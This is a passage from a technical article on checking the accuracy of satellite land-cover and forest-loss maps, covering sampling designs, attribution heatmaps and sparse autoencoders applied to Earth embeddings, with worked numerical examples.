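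Missed loss usually lies close to mapped loss, so Olofsson describes adding a buffer around the mapped loss as a third stratum. Suppose all the missed loss is inside a buffer of 50,000 hectares. If the team moves 200 of the 800 points there and finds loss at 20 of them, the estimate becomes 21,000 ± 2,400 hectares, with half the uncertainty for the same total number of points. But this assumes no loss in the remaining 930,000 hectares. Finding none at the other 600 points would still be compatible with a loss rate of about 0.4% there, or some 3,600 hectares.

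### What the sample would catch

In the plantation example, the slope model is the less accurate of the two once more than a third of the map lies outside the training region. A probability sample of the whole country would show this even if nobody suspected a problem with slope or knew how the model works.

Reporting accuracy by region would make the problem more obvious, with 95% on one side of the border and 50% on the other. Tyukavina and colleagues advise caution in using a map for a country or district if its makers validated it only globally, because accuracy can vary across a map with landscape, persistent cloud and viewing angle. They recommend assessing the smaller area separately and adding sample points there if the original sample has too few.

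Placing more sample points where errors are likely can also reveal differences between maps with similar overall accuracy. The protocol describes a comparison of global water maps in which researchers placed half the sample along shorelines, lakes and river banks. Overall accuracy was 98% to 100% for every map, but accuracy in the error-prone areas ranged from 74% to 89%.

### What the sample can miss

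A probability sample doesn't identify the cause of an error. In the forest loss example, the 40 false detections could come from haze, drought, harvested fields at the forest edge or a change in image processing. The corrected area is valid in each case, which is enough for a national report but doesn't help a team decide how to fix the model.

Small artefacts can also go unnoticed in the sample. If the edge of a satellite pass leaves a thin line of false loss covering 400 hectares, or 2% of the mapped loss, about 4 of the 200 points would fall on it. User's accuracy would drop by about two percentage points, well within its margin of error of almost six. Someone looking at the map would probably notice a straight line across the forest.

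The protocol therefore adds systematic visual checks to the statistics. Reviewers compare the map with reference images cell by cell, looking for clusters of errors that users would notice but that barely affect the accuracy figures. Tyukavina and colleagues also caution users about Dynamic World, a global land cover map that classifies each satellite image separately. One reason is that its classes can be inconsistent where images meet.

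For a whole country, the problem is often sample size. Precision depends on the number of sample points and hardly at all on the share of the land they cover, so estimating an accuracy of about 90% to within two percentage points takes 864 random points whether the area is a county or a continent. In *Strengthening Land Cover Validation*, Tsendbazar, Tyukavina and colleagues compared maps using about 21,000 sample units worldwide and reported results for the 47 countries with more than 100 units. Accuracy varied between countries, but sample size was the main limitation. With 100 independent points and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is plus or minus seven percentage points.

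Tsendbazar and colleagues also tried statistical models that combine the sample points with another map's forest probabilities to estimate forest area in blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres. The models' 95% intervals contained the reference value more often than intervals from the sample alone. These models make local estimates possible, but the estimates depend on the models' assumptions. Where points are sparse, errors in the other map, including any that a shortcut caused, may also affect the estimates.

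Errors in the reference labels can distort an area estimate more than a small sample does. If interpreters wrongly recorded loss at eight (1%) of the 800 points outside the mapped loss, the estimated area would rise from 20,900 to 30,700 hectares, and the map would seem to miss almost half the loss. Adding more points with the same error rate wouldn't fix this.

That kind of mistake makes a map look worse than it is, but errors shared with the map make it look better. If interpreters label forest loss from the same hazy images that misled the model, they may also mistake the haze for cleared land, and their labels will then count the model's errors as correct. The protocol describes a simulation of this effect by Radoux and Bogaert. They created maps with accuracies from 80% to 93%, and reference datasets that each shared half their errors with one of the maps. Under each dataset, the map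 that shared its errors scored highest, even when that map was really up to 13 points less accurate than another. Hiding the map from the interpreters wouldn't prevent this if they are looking at the same haze, but giving them images from another date or sensor might.

Finally, the result applies only to the map the team sampled. A model that uses the number of radar images as a cue could produce an accurate map one year and a poor one the next if a satellite fails. Changes in the data or processing can also make one year's errors look like a trend, which is the main issue in the dispute over European forest harvests described later.

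Stage 4 addresses this by requiring updated validation. For the 100-metre Copernicus land cover maps, experts had labelled 21,752 sites for 2015. To cover 2016 to 2019, they rechecked a random 40% of the sites and another 6% that an algorithm had flagged for possible change, then added 6,720 sites where change seemed likely. Few mapping programmes update their validation, and Tyukavina and colleagues name the lack of dedicated funding as a major obstacle. The update also comes after the map, so people may already have used a flawed map.

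### Turning the sample into a test for cues

A team can stratify a probability sample by any property it knows for every pixel. Tyukavina and colleagues mention countries, years and auxiliary variables linked to the class. The protocol uses strata mainly to report by region or make estimates more precise, but a team could also define them by a suspected cue. The team can also regroup points it has already labelled, provided it keeps the original weights.

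For example, suppose half of the mapped forest loss lies in places with few clear images and half in places with many, with 100 of the 200 points in each half.

| Mapped loss | Points | Real loss | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few clear images | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| Many clear images | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Both | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The difference is 36 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. The overall figure of 80% does not show this difference, and the team found it without labeling any new points.

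A gap like this doesn't prove that the model uses the number of images as a cue, since loss is also harder to detect with less data. The direction of the errors helps separate the two explanations. If the model treats few images as evidence of loss, it should report too much loss where images are scarce and miss more loss where they are plentiful. If the task is harder with few images, both false detections and missed loss should be more common where images are scarce.

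The same reasoning applies to other cues:

| Suspected cue | Strata | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Images from the leafy season or from after leaf fall | False loss in deciduous forest after leaf fall, but not in evergreen forest |
| Processing change of January 2022 | Image pairs that span the change or don't | False loss mainly in pairs that span it |
| Region | Inside or outside the area with training labels | Errors that increase at its border and lean towards the class that is common inside it |

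These patterns are still correlations. Places with few clear images are often mountainous, and steep slopes also cause errors. Comparing points on similar terrain would reduce that problem. Showing that the cue itself changes the prediction requires a counterfactual test that alters only the cue.

The test for missed loss is harder to run than the one for false loss because the sample contains only four missed cases. Even if the cue had no effect, all four would fall in the same half of the map one time in eight. An 80% chance of detecting a fourfold difference in the rate of missed loss, such as 0.8% against 0.2%, would require about 2,200 points in each half.

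The buffer stratum greatly reduces the number of points this takes. If all the missed loss lies within the buffer, about 10% of the buffer has missed loss, and a fourfold difference between the halves would be roughly 16% against 4%. Detecting that difference takes about 95 points in each half, so the 200 buffer points from the area estimate would be enough. The method works only when the map shows at least part of each cleared area. If a shortcut makes a model miss all the loss in a district, there will be no mapped loss to buffer, and the team will need points spread across the district.

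## What do attribution maps reveal about satellite-image models?

A probability sample can show that a map has too much false forest loss where clear images are scarce, but not which part of the input led the model to predict loss. Researchers look for this with attribution maps, which score how much each pixel, spectral band or date contributed to one prediction and are usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. Ideally, a shortcut would appear as a bright spot on an irrelevant part of the image, like the metal token on the hospital X-rays. Shortcuts are harder to spot in satellite images, because one land-cover class often fills the whole image and many spurious cues aren't confined to one part of it.

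### Three ways to compute the scores

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where a certain pattern occurs.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the grids from the last convolutional layer.
2. For every cell of every grid, calculate the gradient of the class score, which is how fast the score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly.
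3. Average the gradients over each grid to get one weight per grid.
4. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together and set negative totals to zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Suppose a grid that responds to planting rows has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to bare rock has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 1 in these grids gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with values of 0 and 5 gets −1, which becomes 0.

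The heatmap is coarse because a standard ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, shrinks an image 256 pixels wide to an 8 by 8 grid. With Sentinel-2, each cell covers 320 metres. The network has also mixed the spectral bands by then, so the heatmap can't show how much each one contributed. If the filters slide along a time series instead of an image, the same steps give a score for each date.

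Occlusion works with any model, because it only needs the predictions:

1. Record the class score for the original image.
2. Replace a patch of the image with a fixed value, called the baseline, and record the score again.
3. Subtract the new score from the old one. A large drop suggests that the patch mattered.
4. Move the patch and repeat. Each pixel's score is the average drop over all the patches that covered it.

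An analyst can score a band's importance by replacing that band across the whole image, and a date's importance by removing it from the series. Campos-Taberner and colleagues altered the inputs of a land-use model in this general way and found that the model depended most on summer images and on the red and near-infrared bands.

Other methods divide the prediction among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and works backwards through the network, passing each unit's share to the units that feed it in proportion to what each contributed. The pixels' shares therefore add up to the class score. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the score for the image and the score for a baseline image.

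SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff fairly among players. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input becomes known, over every order in which the inputs could become known:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i, and f(S) is the model's average prediction given only the inputs in S.

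Suppose the plantation model predicts a probability of 0.50 on average. It predicts 0.90 given only that the ground is flat, 0.70 given only that the canopy has rows, and 0.95 given both. Slope adds 0.40 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.325. Canopy adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, so its share is 0.125. The shares add up to 0.45, the difference between 0.95 and 0.50.

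Exact Shapley values require a sum over all subsets of the inputs. The 13 bands of one Sentinel-2 pixel already have 8,192 subsets, so software approximates the sum. The usual approximations treat inputs as independent, but neighbouring bands and dates are correlated. The software may therefore run the model on impossible pixels, such as one with the green reflectance of snow and the red reflectance of forest.

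### Uses in remote sensing up to 2023

In *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), Höhl, Obadic and colleagues reviewed studies from 2017 to October 2023 that used explanation methods in remote sensing. They screened 964 papers from database searches, kept 147 and added 60 from their own collections. SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's predictions on altered copies of one input, formed the largest group, with more than 94 publications. Grad-CAM and other methods that work backwards through a network appeared in 72, and occlusion and related methods in 56.

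The most common aim of the reviewed studies was to check a model, for example by comparing how different networks reach their predictions. The review sorts papers by aim, so it gives examples of flaws but doesn't report how often studies found them. More than 90% of the studies judged their explanations only by looking at examples. Fifteen measured explanation quality, and one asked experts to assess the explanations. The reviewers warn that people tend to accept explanations that fit their expectations, so an analyst who expects a crop model to rely on fields may be satisfied with any heatmap that highlights fields.

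Attribution can be most direct when the inputs are named variables, such as slope or elevation. In three of the land-cover studies in the review, terrain ranked above every satellite measurement, with slope first in two and elevation first in one. The reviewers concluded from this that terrain data are valuable. That may be true, but the slope model in the plantation example would produce the same ranking, and it fails in the new region.

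In one crop-mapping study in the review, researchers tested the weights that a transformer assigned to the dates in a time series. They retrained the model on only the 15 dates with the highest weights and got almost the same accuracy as with the full series. This is better evidence that those dates mattered than the weights alone, but it doesn't show whether the model used them to follow the crop's growth or to pick up a pattern specific to that year.

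### Testing the methods on satellite images

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested five attribution methods and ten of the scores that researchers use to judge them. The methods were Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT, with a map of random numbers for comparison. The team trained networks on three datasets:

- BigEarthNet has Sentinel-2 images of ten European countries, with 10-metre pixels.
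- DeepGlobe has colour images of Thailand, Indonesia and India, with half-metre pixels.
- Five Billion Pixels has images of China from the Gaofen-2 satellite, with 4-metre pixels.

Nobody knows the true explanation of a network's prediction, so each score measures an explanation's quality only indirectly. To test the scores, Klotz and colleagues added noise to the images or to the network's weights. A reliable score should change when the noise changes the predicted class and stay the same otherwise. The table gives the reliability, from 0 to 1, of the two scores in each group.

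| Group | What the scores measure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether the map stays stable when the image changes slightly | 0.79, 0.68 |
| Randomisation | Whether the map changes with random weights or for another class | 0.68, 0.60 |
| Complexity | Whether the map concentrates on a few pixels | 0.63, 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | Whether the prediction weakens without the highlighted pixels | 0.60, 0.56 |
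| Localisation | Whether the highlighted pixels lie on the labelled class | 0.52, 0.51 |

The localisation scores did little better on this test than a score that never changed, which would pass half of it.

### When one class fills the image

A network gave farmland a probability of 0.90 in one DeepGlobe image. Covering a rectangle of the image with black raised the probability to 0.99, so an occlusion map would show the hidden farmland as evidence against farmland. With most of the image black, the probability was still 0.38.

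Covering part of a satellite image can have little effect on the prediction, partly because the same evidence appears across the image. The experiments covered patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 17% of a 120-by-120 image. If farmland fills the image, the remaining 83% still gives the network plenty of evidence. Covering the head in a photograph of a dog, by contrast, removes something that occurs only once. LIME has the same weakness, because hiding a few segments of a uniform landscape barely changes the prediction.

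Using black as the baseline causes a separate problem because black pixels are unlike anything in the training data, and a network's response to unfamiliar input is unpredictable. The problem is worse with infrared bands, where a value of zero hardly ever occurs. Faithfulness scores have both problems because they also cover pixels. Occlusion had the best average on one of these scores, but that result means little because the method and the score share a flaw. Filling the covered pixels with the average value and removing the least important segments first raised the reliability of the other score on BigEarthNet from 0.61 to 0.75.

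Localisation scores also fail when one class fills the image. One such score is the share of a map's highest-ranked pixels that lie on the labelled class, so if forest covers the whole image, any map scores 1. Even where several classes were present, the score hardly separated good maps from bad ones. On BigEarthNet, the five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.50, against 0.47 for random numbers. On Five Billion Pixels, LRP scored 0.43, slightly below the random map's 0.45. The gap was widest on DeepGlobe, where Grad-CAM scored 0.74 and the random map 0.59.

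Localisation is also a poor guide for finding shortcuts. If a network recognises ships by the sea around them, an accurate heatmap should highlight the water and would therefore get a lower localisation score.

Large classes also distort pixel values and complexity scores. LRP distributes a fixed total of relevance, so a class that covers more ground gets less per pixel. In an image with farmland and a smaller built-up area, the network was about equally confident of both, but the highest pixel value was 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for the built-up area. Complexity metrics give better scores to maps that highlight smaller areas. In an image that was almost entirely forest, an occlusion map that highlighted all the forest scored 0.08 for sparseness, while an LRP map that highlighted one small part scored 0.47.

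Klotz and colleagues recommend starting with Grad-CAM because it performed best overall and takes about a tenth of a second per image. However, it can miss repeated objects because it averages the gradients over the whole grid. In one scene they cite, it marked only one of five aeroplanes. They also caution that a reliable score may not be valid. None of their experiments planted a known shortcut, so the ranking shows which maps behave consistently, not which would expose a spurious cue.

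### Salience and the watermark experiment

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in ordinary photographs. They trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs in three settings. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the confounded setting, on half of each in the balanced setting, and on none of the training images in the third.

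The networks in the confounded setting learned the shortcut. Each network's score is the probability that it ranks a random dog photo as more dog-like than a random cat photo, so guessing would score 0.5. These networks scored 0.92 on test images with the same watermark pattern as their training images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks from the balanced setting scored 0.89 on both test sets.

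Attribution maps can highlight a watermark even when the network hasn't learned to rely on it. Clark and colleagues tested five methods: two versions of LRP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and Deconvolution. For each map, they divided the average attribution inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whatever the network had learned. Attribution to the watermark was highest for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio across the three settings, while whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%.

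The maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model. The researchers then reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark got less attribution than the same area without it. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, affects these maps much more than the information a network uses.

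In a heatmap of a satellite image, a bright line along a swath edge is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the edge might stand out in any network's heatmap. A useful control would be a second network trained on data in which the edge is equally common in every class. If its heatmap looks the same, the bright line is not evidence that the first network learned a shortcut.

Attribution can also highlight an input that a model uses for a good reason. Suppose haze adds the same amount to a pixel's blue and red reflectance, and blue carries no other information. The best model subtracts blue from red to remove the haze. Attribution will rank blue highly even though blue alone can't predict the class. A team that removed blue as a shortcut would make the model worse. Clark and colleagues call such inputs suppressors.

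The experiment was limited to one type of network and default settings, and it did not include Grad-CAM or occlusion. Occlusion measures a real change in the prediction, so it may depend more on the model than the tested methods do. Höhl and colleagues describe a study in which Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, when researchers randomised the network's weights, but the maps were not very faithful to the network's predictions.

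### Cases where attribution exposed a weakness

In their study of cloudy Sentinel-2 images, Gawlikowski and colleagues used Grad-CAM to investigate one network's errors. The network classified a lake correctly in a clear image, and the heatmap covered the whole lake. In the cloudy image, the network mistook the lake for a city, and the heatmap for "urban" was concentrated on the few buildings still visible at the edge. When the network labelled shaded cropland as water, the heatmap covered the cloud's shadow.

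They also found that small scattered clouds can make smooth land look patchy. The network labelled one grassland image with 40% cloud as cropland, and the heatmap was brightest on the clouds and shadows. Overall, it labelled 48% of the cloudy grassland images as cropland, about twice as many as it got right.

The watermark experiment is a reason to be cautious about these heatmaps, since a map driven by visual salience would highlight bright clouds and dark shadows anyway. The stronger evidence is that the prediction changed between each cloudy image and a clear image of the same place from the same year and season. The heatmaps then suggested which part of the scene was responsible.

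*Opening the Black-Box* describes how Beker and colleagues used heatmaps to help improve a network that detects ground deformation around volcanoes. They first trained the network on simulated data. When they applied it to real data, Grad-CAM helped them identify patterns that the network mistook for deformation and that the simulation had left out. They then trained it further on a mix of real and simulated data that included those patterns, and its performance improved.

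*Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* examines the winner of the HYPERVIEW challenge, a contest to estimate soil properties from images with many narrow spectral bands. The winning model also inspired one on board the INTUITION-1 satellite mission. The researchers used explanation methods to identify the winner's shortcomings, and built a model that used 1% of the input features and lost at most 5% in performance. Almost all of the winner's inputs were therefore nearly redundant, which is a weakness because unnecessary inputs give a model more chances to pick up accidental correlations. The result doesn't show that the remaining 1% of features measure soil properties, because a strong spurious cue would survive the same cut.

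In all three cases, the researchers had evidence besides the heatmap: a clear image of the same place, better results after retraining, or a smaller model that worked almost as well.

### Cues that are spread over the whole image

Heatmaps are best suited to cues that have a location, such as a seam between two satellite passes. If a damage model uses the surrounding street to classify a house, a sufficiently detailed heatmap could highlight the neighbouring roofs. Season, haze and calibration usually affect every pixel, so no highlighted area would look wrong.

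If a survey team labelled farms in the dry season and other land in the wet season, one model might recognise farms by field shape and another by the pale colour of dry vegetation. Both heatmaps could be brightest on the fields, so an analyst would probably approve both models.

A shift that affects every pixel equally can disappear from an attribution map. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel's red reflectance by the same weight and sums the results, and someone forgets to correct for the 2022 offset in Sentinel-2 data. Every pixel's reflectance rises by 0.1, so every pixel's contribution changes by the same amount. Software often rescales a heatmap so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which removes this change from the heatmap, although the prediction may have changed substantially.

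Scores for bands and dates avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on location. If a crop model relies almost entirely on one week in May, an analyst can check whether the field team visited that week. But a model that correctly tracks wheat growth may rely on the same week and bands, and the scores can't distinguish the two models because they show which measurements a model used, not how it used them.

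A second experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that attribution may fail to reveal a shortcut even when the cue has a separate input. They split 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles into hue, lightness and saturation. To create the shortcut, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. The networks again learned it, and their score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer related to the class. Four of the five attribution methods gave lightness a larger share of the attribution in bright images and a smaller share in dark images, whether or not it had been informative in training. With the fifth, deconvolution, the share shifted only for networks that had learned the shortcut. Like haze or a calibration error, a change in lightness has no edges or location, but it is only a rough stand-in for them.

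Attribution is also harder to interpret for many newer maps, because their classifiers take embeddings as input. SHAP can rank an embedding's dimensions by importance, but the dimensions have no labels, so the ranking doesn't show which cue the classifier uses. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to solve this.

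## How are features extracted from an embedding, and can their labels be trusted?

Some dimensions of an embedding follow real properties of the land. El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, found one AlphaEarth dimension that rose with the greenness of Moroccan farmland and another that fell as its vegetation got wetter (rank correlations of about 0.72 and −0.72). But one dimension can follow several things. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, examined one Tessera dimension in an area of Iowa. Of the 2% of pixels with the highest values, 68% were developed land, and of the 2% with the lowest, 93% were corn.

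Researchers look for more interpretable features in an embedding in two ways. A linear probe tests whether the embedding contains information about a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts recurring patterns without labels, and researchers name them afterwards.

### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts one property from a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions:

prediction = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_D e_D + b

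Here e₁ to e_D are the D numbers of the embedding. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on places where the property is known. If the probe works on other places, the embedding contains the property in a form that a simple classifier could also use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique to study each layer of a neural network.

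In the solar-farm experiment, Zhang and colleagues used probes of this kind to predict locations from embeddings. They also tried neural networks with up to eight hidden layers, but the average error for AlphaEarth stayed between 168 and 193 kilometres whichever model they used. A weighted sum was therefore enough to extract the location information that the larger models found.

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the embedding. For language models, Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed fitting the same probe to random labels and trusting it only if it does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. In a similar check, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the locations of groups of neighbouring farms 999 times, and no probe fitted to shuffled locations did as well as the real one. According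 to *Excess Separability* (2026), a failed linear probe shows only that a weighted sum of the embedding's values can't recover the property, which may still be there in another form.

*Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which probes given the full AlphaEarth embedding reconstructed 14 of 26 environmental variables with an R² above 0.90, including temperature and elevation at close to 0.97. A crop classifier trained on these embeddings could therefore use elevation as a shortcut even without an elevation map as input.

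Each probe needs labels for the property in question, and good maps exist for only some properties. *PiCo* (2026) instead used a physical model of how light travels through a canopy to simulate satellite observations of forests, then used these to find the directions in embedding space that correspond to seven properties of leaves and canopies. Classifiers of forest type and tree species that received only these properties kept 70.0% to 93.8% of the accuracy they had with the full embedding. However, a team still has to suspect a cue, such as haze, before it can simulate it or fit a probe for it.

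### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE extracts features using only the embeddings. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe for language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for land because one place usually has only a few types of land cover.

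Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on AlphaEarth and Tessera embeddings from around the world. Each SAE has a dictionary of directions, called atoms, and processes one pixel at a time:

1. The encoder multiplies the embedding e by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each atom. The result is one score per atom.
2. A sparsity rule, S, sets most of the scores to zero. The remaining numbers form the code, z. Entry j of the code is the activation of feature j at that pixel.
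3. The decoder multiplies each non-zero activation by its atom, adds up the results and adds a constant vector b. The sum, ê, is the reconstruction.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared difference between e and ê as small as possible.

In symbols:

z = S(W_enc e + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖e − ê‖² = Σᵢ (eᵢ − êᵢ)²

The columns of W_dec are the atoms. The program rescales them to length 1 before every training step, so each activation is the size of its atom's contribution.

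For example, take the three-number embedding e = (0.55, 0.70, 0.30), a dictionary of five atoms, and a rule that keeps the two highest scores.

| Atom | Direction | Encoder score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −0.10 | 0 |

Atom 4 has encoder weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 and a constant of 0.01, so its score is 0.33 + 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.90. With b set to zero, the reconstruction is 0.90 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.30 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.54, 0.72, 0.30), and the loss is 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005. If a researcher later found that feature 4 was active on forest and feature 3 on wet ground, they would interpret this pixel as wet forest.

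Without the sparsity rule, there would be countless ways to write the embedding as a mixture of five atoms, and no atom would need to specialise. Benson and colleagues compared three versions of the rule:

- ReLU+ℓ₁ sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty to the loss, λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.
- BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a large batch of pixels, so that a pixel has k active features on average and a complicated pixel can have more. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection.
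- Matryoshka adds a second reconstruction term to BatchTopK. In the main version, the first 205 atoms must also reconstruct the embedding on their own, which pushes broad, common patterns into that part of the dictionary.

The main SAEs had 1,024 atoms, 16 times the number of dimensions in AlphaEarth and 8 times the number in Tessera, with about 16 atoms active per pixel. Using 512 or 2,048 atoms instead changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point. Some atoms can end up inactive on every pixel, so two of the SAE versions include an extra loss term to revive them, which doesn't always work. With 32 atoms active per pixel, 75% of the Matryoshka atoms for AlphaEarth were never active. Median training time on one GPU was 22 minutes for AlphaEarth and 58 minutes for Tessera.

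### Testing an SAE against a random dictionary

To interpret an SAE feature in a language model, researchers usually have another language model read the passages on which the feature is active and describe what they have in common. No established equivalent exists for satellite pixels. Benson and colleagues instead scored their SAEs on how well the code reconstructs the embedding, over what distances the features vary, and how well the features agree with existing maps. They used the 2024 embeddings of about 210,000 randomly chosen patches of land, each 640 metres wide, and kept about 100,000 for testing.

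They compared each score with that of a frozen-decoder baseline, an SAE of the same size and sparsity whose atoms are fixed random directions, so only its encoder learns. If the baseline matches the fully trained SAE on a score, that score isn't evidence that training found meaningful directions.

The baseline comes from research on language models. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions whose atoms or encoder weights stayed at or near random values. On an automated interpretability test, the random versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. In many settings, SAEs trained on randomised models got similar scores to SAEs trained on trained language models.

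The trained dictionary was clearly better at reconstructing the embeddings. The table shows the share of the embeddings' variance that each method leaves unexplained with 16 numbers per pixel. Principal components are the directions along which the embeddings vary most.

| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 2.7% | 8% |
| Frozen-decoder baseline | 22% | 47% |
| 16 strongest principal components, chosen for each pixel | 12% | 28% |
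| First 16 principal components, same for every pixel | 30% | 48% |
| 16 raw dimensions with the largest variance | 68% | 88% |

Some of the SAE's advantage comes from choosing different components for each pixel, since doing this with ordinary principal components closes 67% of the gap for AlphaEarth and 50% for Tessera. Learning the atoms also matters, since the trained SAE leaves about an eighth as much of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained as the random dictionary does with the same number of active features.

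However, an SAE can reconstruct its input well even if its atoms don't match real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all from among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. If Earth embeddings behave similarly, SAEs are most likely to miss rare cues, such as a narrow seam between satellite passes.

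For the spatial criterion, Benson and colleagues computed a semivariance curve for each feature's activation, scaled so that it levels off at 1, and defined the correlation length as the distance at which the curve reaches 0.63. The median correlation length was 1,240 kilometres for a raw AlphaEarth dimension, 200 to 270 for a principal component or similar combination of dimensions, and 20 to 33 for an SAE feature. So raw dimensions mostly distinguish distant places, while many SAE features change from one landscape to the next. The frozen-decoder baseline also had a short median, 23 kilometres, so the finer scale comes from sparsity and not from a learned dictionary.

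### Agreement with reference maps

To find out what the features represent, Benson and colleagues collected 14 maps of land cover, roads, soils, landforms and other properties, and sorted the maps' classes into 20 concept groups such as "forest", "water" and "cropland". For each feature and class, they calculated the probability that the feature's activation is higher on a random pixel of the class than on a random pixel outside it. A score of 0.5 means the feature doesn't distinguish the class at all, and 1 means it does so perfectly. Scores below 0.5 are reversed, so that 0.3 counts as 0.7, because a feature can also match a class by being less active there than elsewhere. A feature aligns with a group if it scores at least 0.65 on any class in that group.

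| AlphaEarth representation | Concept groups per feature |
|---|---|
| Raw dimension | Median of 12 |
| Principal component | Median of 9 |
| Matryoshka SAE feature | 88% align with at most one group |
| Frozen-decoder feature | 89% align with at most one group |

The SAE figures cover only features that separate at least one class slightly better than chance. The Matryoshka SAE had 672 such features, of which 8% aligned with exactly one group and 80% with none. The frozen-decoder baseline was just as specific, and more of its features aligned with at least one group (234, compared with 136 for the Matryoshka SAE). Results for Tessera were similar, with 93% of trained features and 97% of baseline features aligning with at most one group.

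The reason lies in how the score treats a feature that is silent on most pixels. Suppose a feature is active on a share *p* of forest pixels and a share *q* of all other pixels, always with the same strength. If ties count as half, the score is

A = 0.5 + (p − q) / 2

A score of 0.65 requires *p* to exceed *q* by 0.30, so the feature must be active on at least 30% of forest pixels. But only 16 of the 1,024 features are active on each pixel, so the average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels. If forest covers 30% of the land and such a feature is active only on forest, it is active on about 5% of forest pixels and scores 0.53. The test would count it as matching nothing. A feature with average activity can pass only for a class that covers about 5% of the land or less.

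This arithmetic is the same for learned and random atoms, which is why the two dictionaries get nearly the same result. The 88% figure shows that sparse features are rarely active, so few can match several groups, but not that each one represents a single concept. Benson and colleagues make the same point about the 80% that match no group, which may represent something the maps leave out or nothing a person would name.

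A few measures favoured the trained SAE. At a looser threshold of 0.60, a trained BatchTopK SAE had a matching feature for 140 of 159 classes and the frozen-decoder baseline for 129, though each figure comes from a single training run and the raw dimensions covered 151. Benson and colleagues also used two scores from *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026), which measure how similar the places where a feature is active look and how close together they are. Trained SAEs averaged higher than the baseline on both, but on AlphaEarth the baseline achieved 83% to 87% of their gain over a uniform feature on similarity and 69% to 81% on closeness. In a search for shortcuts, a high closeness score needs careful interpretation, because it means that the feature marks a region.

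### What the label "forest" means

A feature that does pass the test can still be a poor guide to its label. Take two hypothetical features in a country where 30% of the land is forest:

| | Active on forest pixels | Active on other pixels | Score | Forest share of its active pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 30% | 0% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Feature B | 60% | 30% | 0.65 | 46% |

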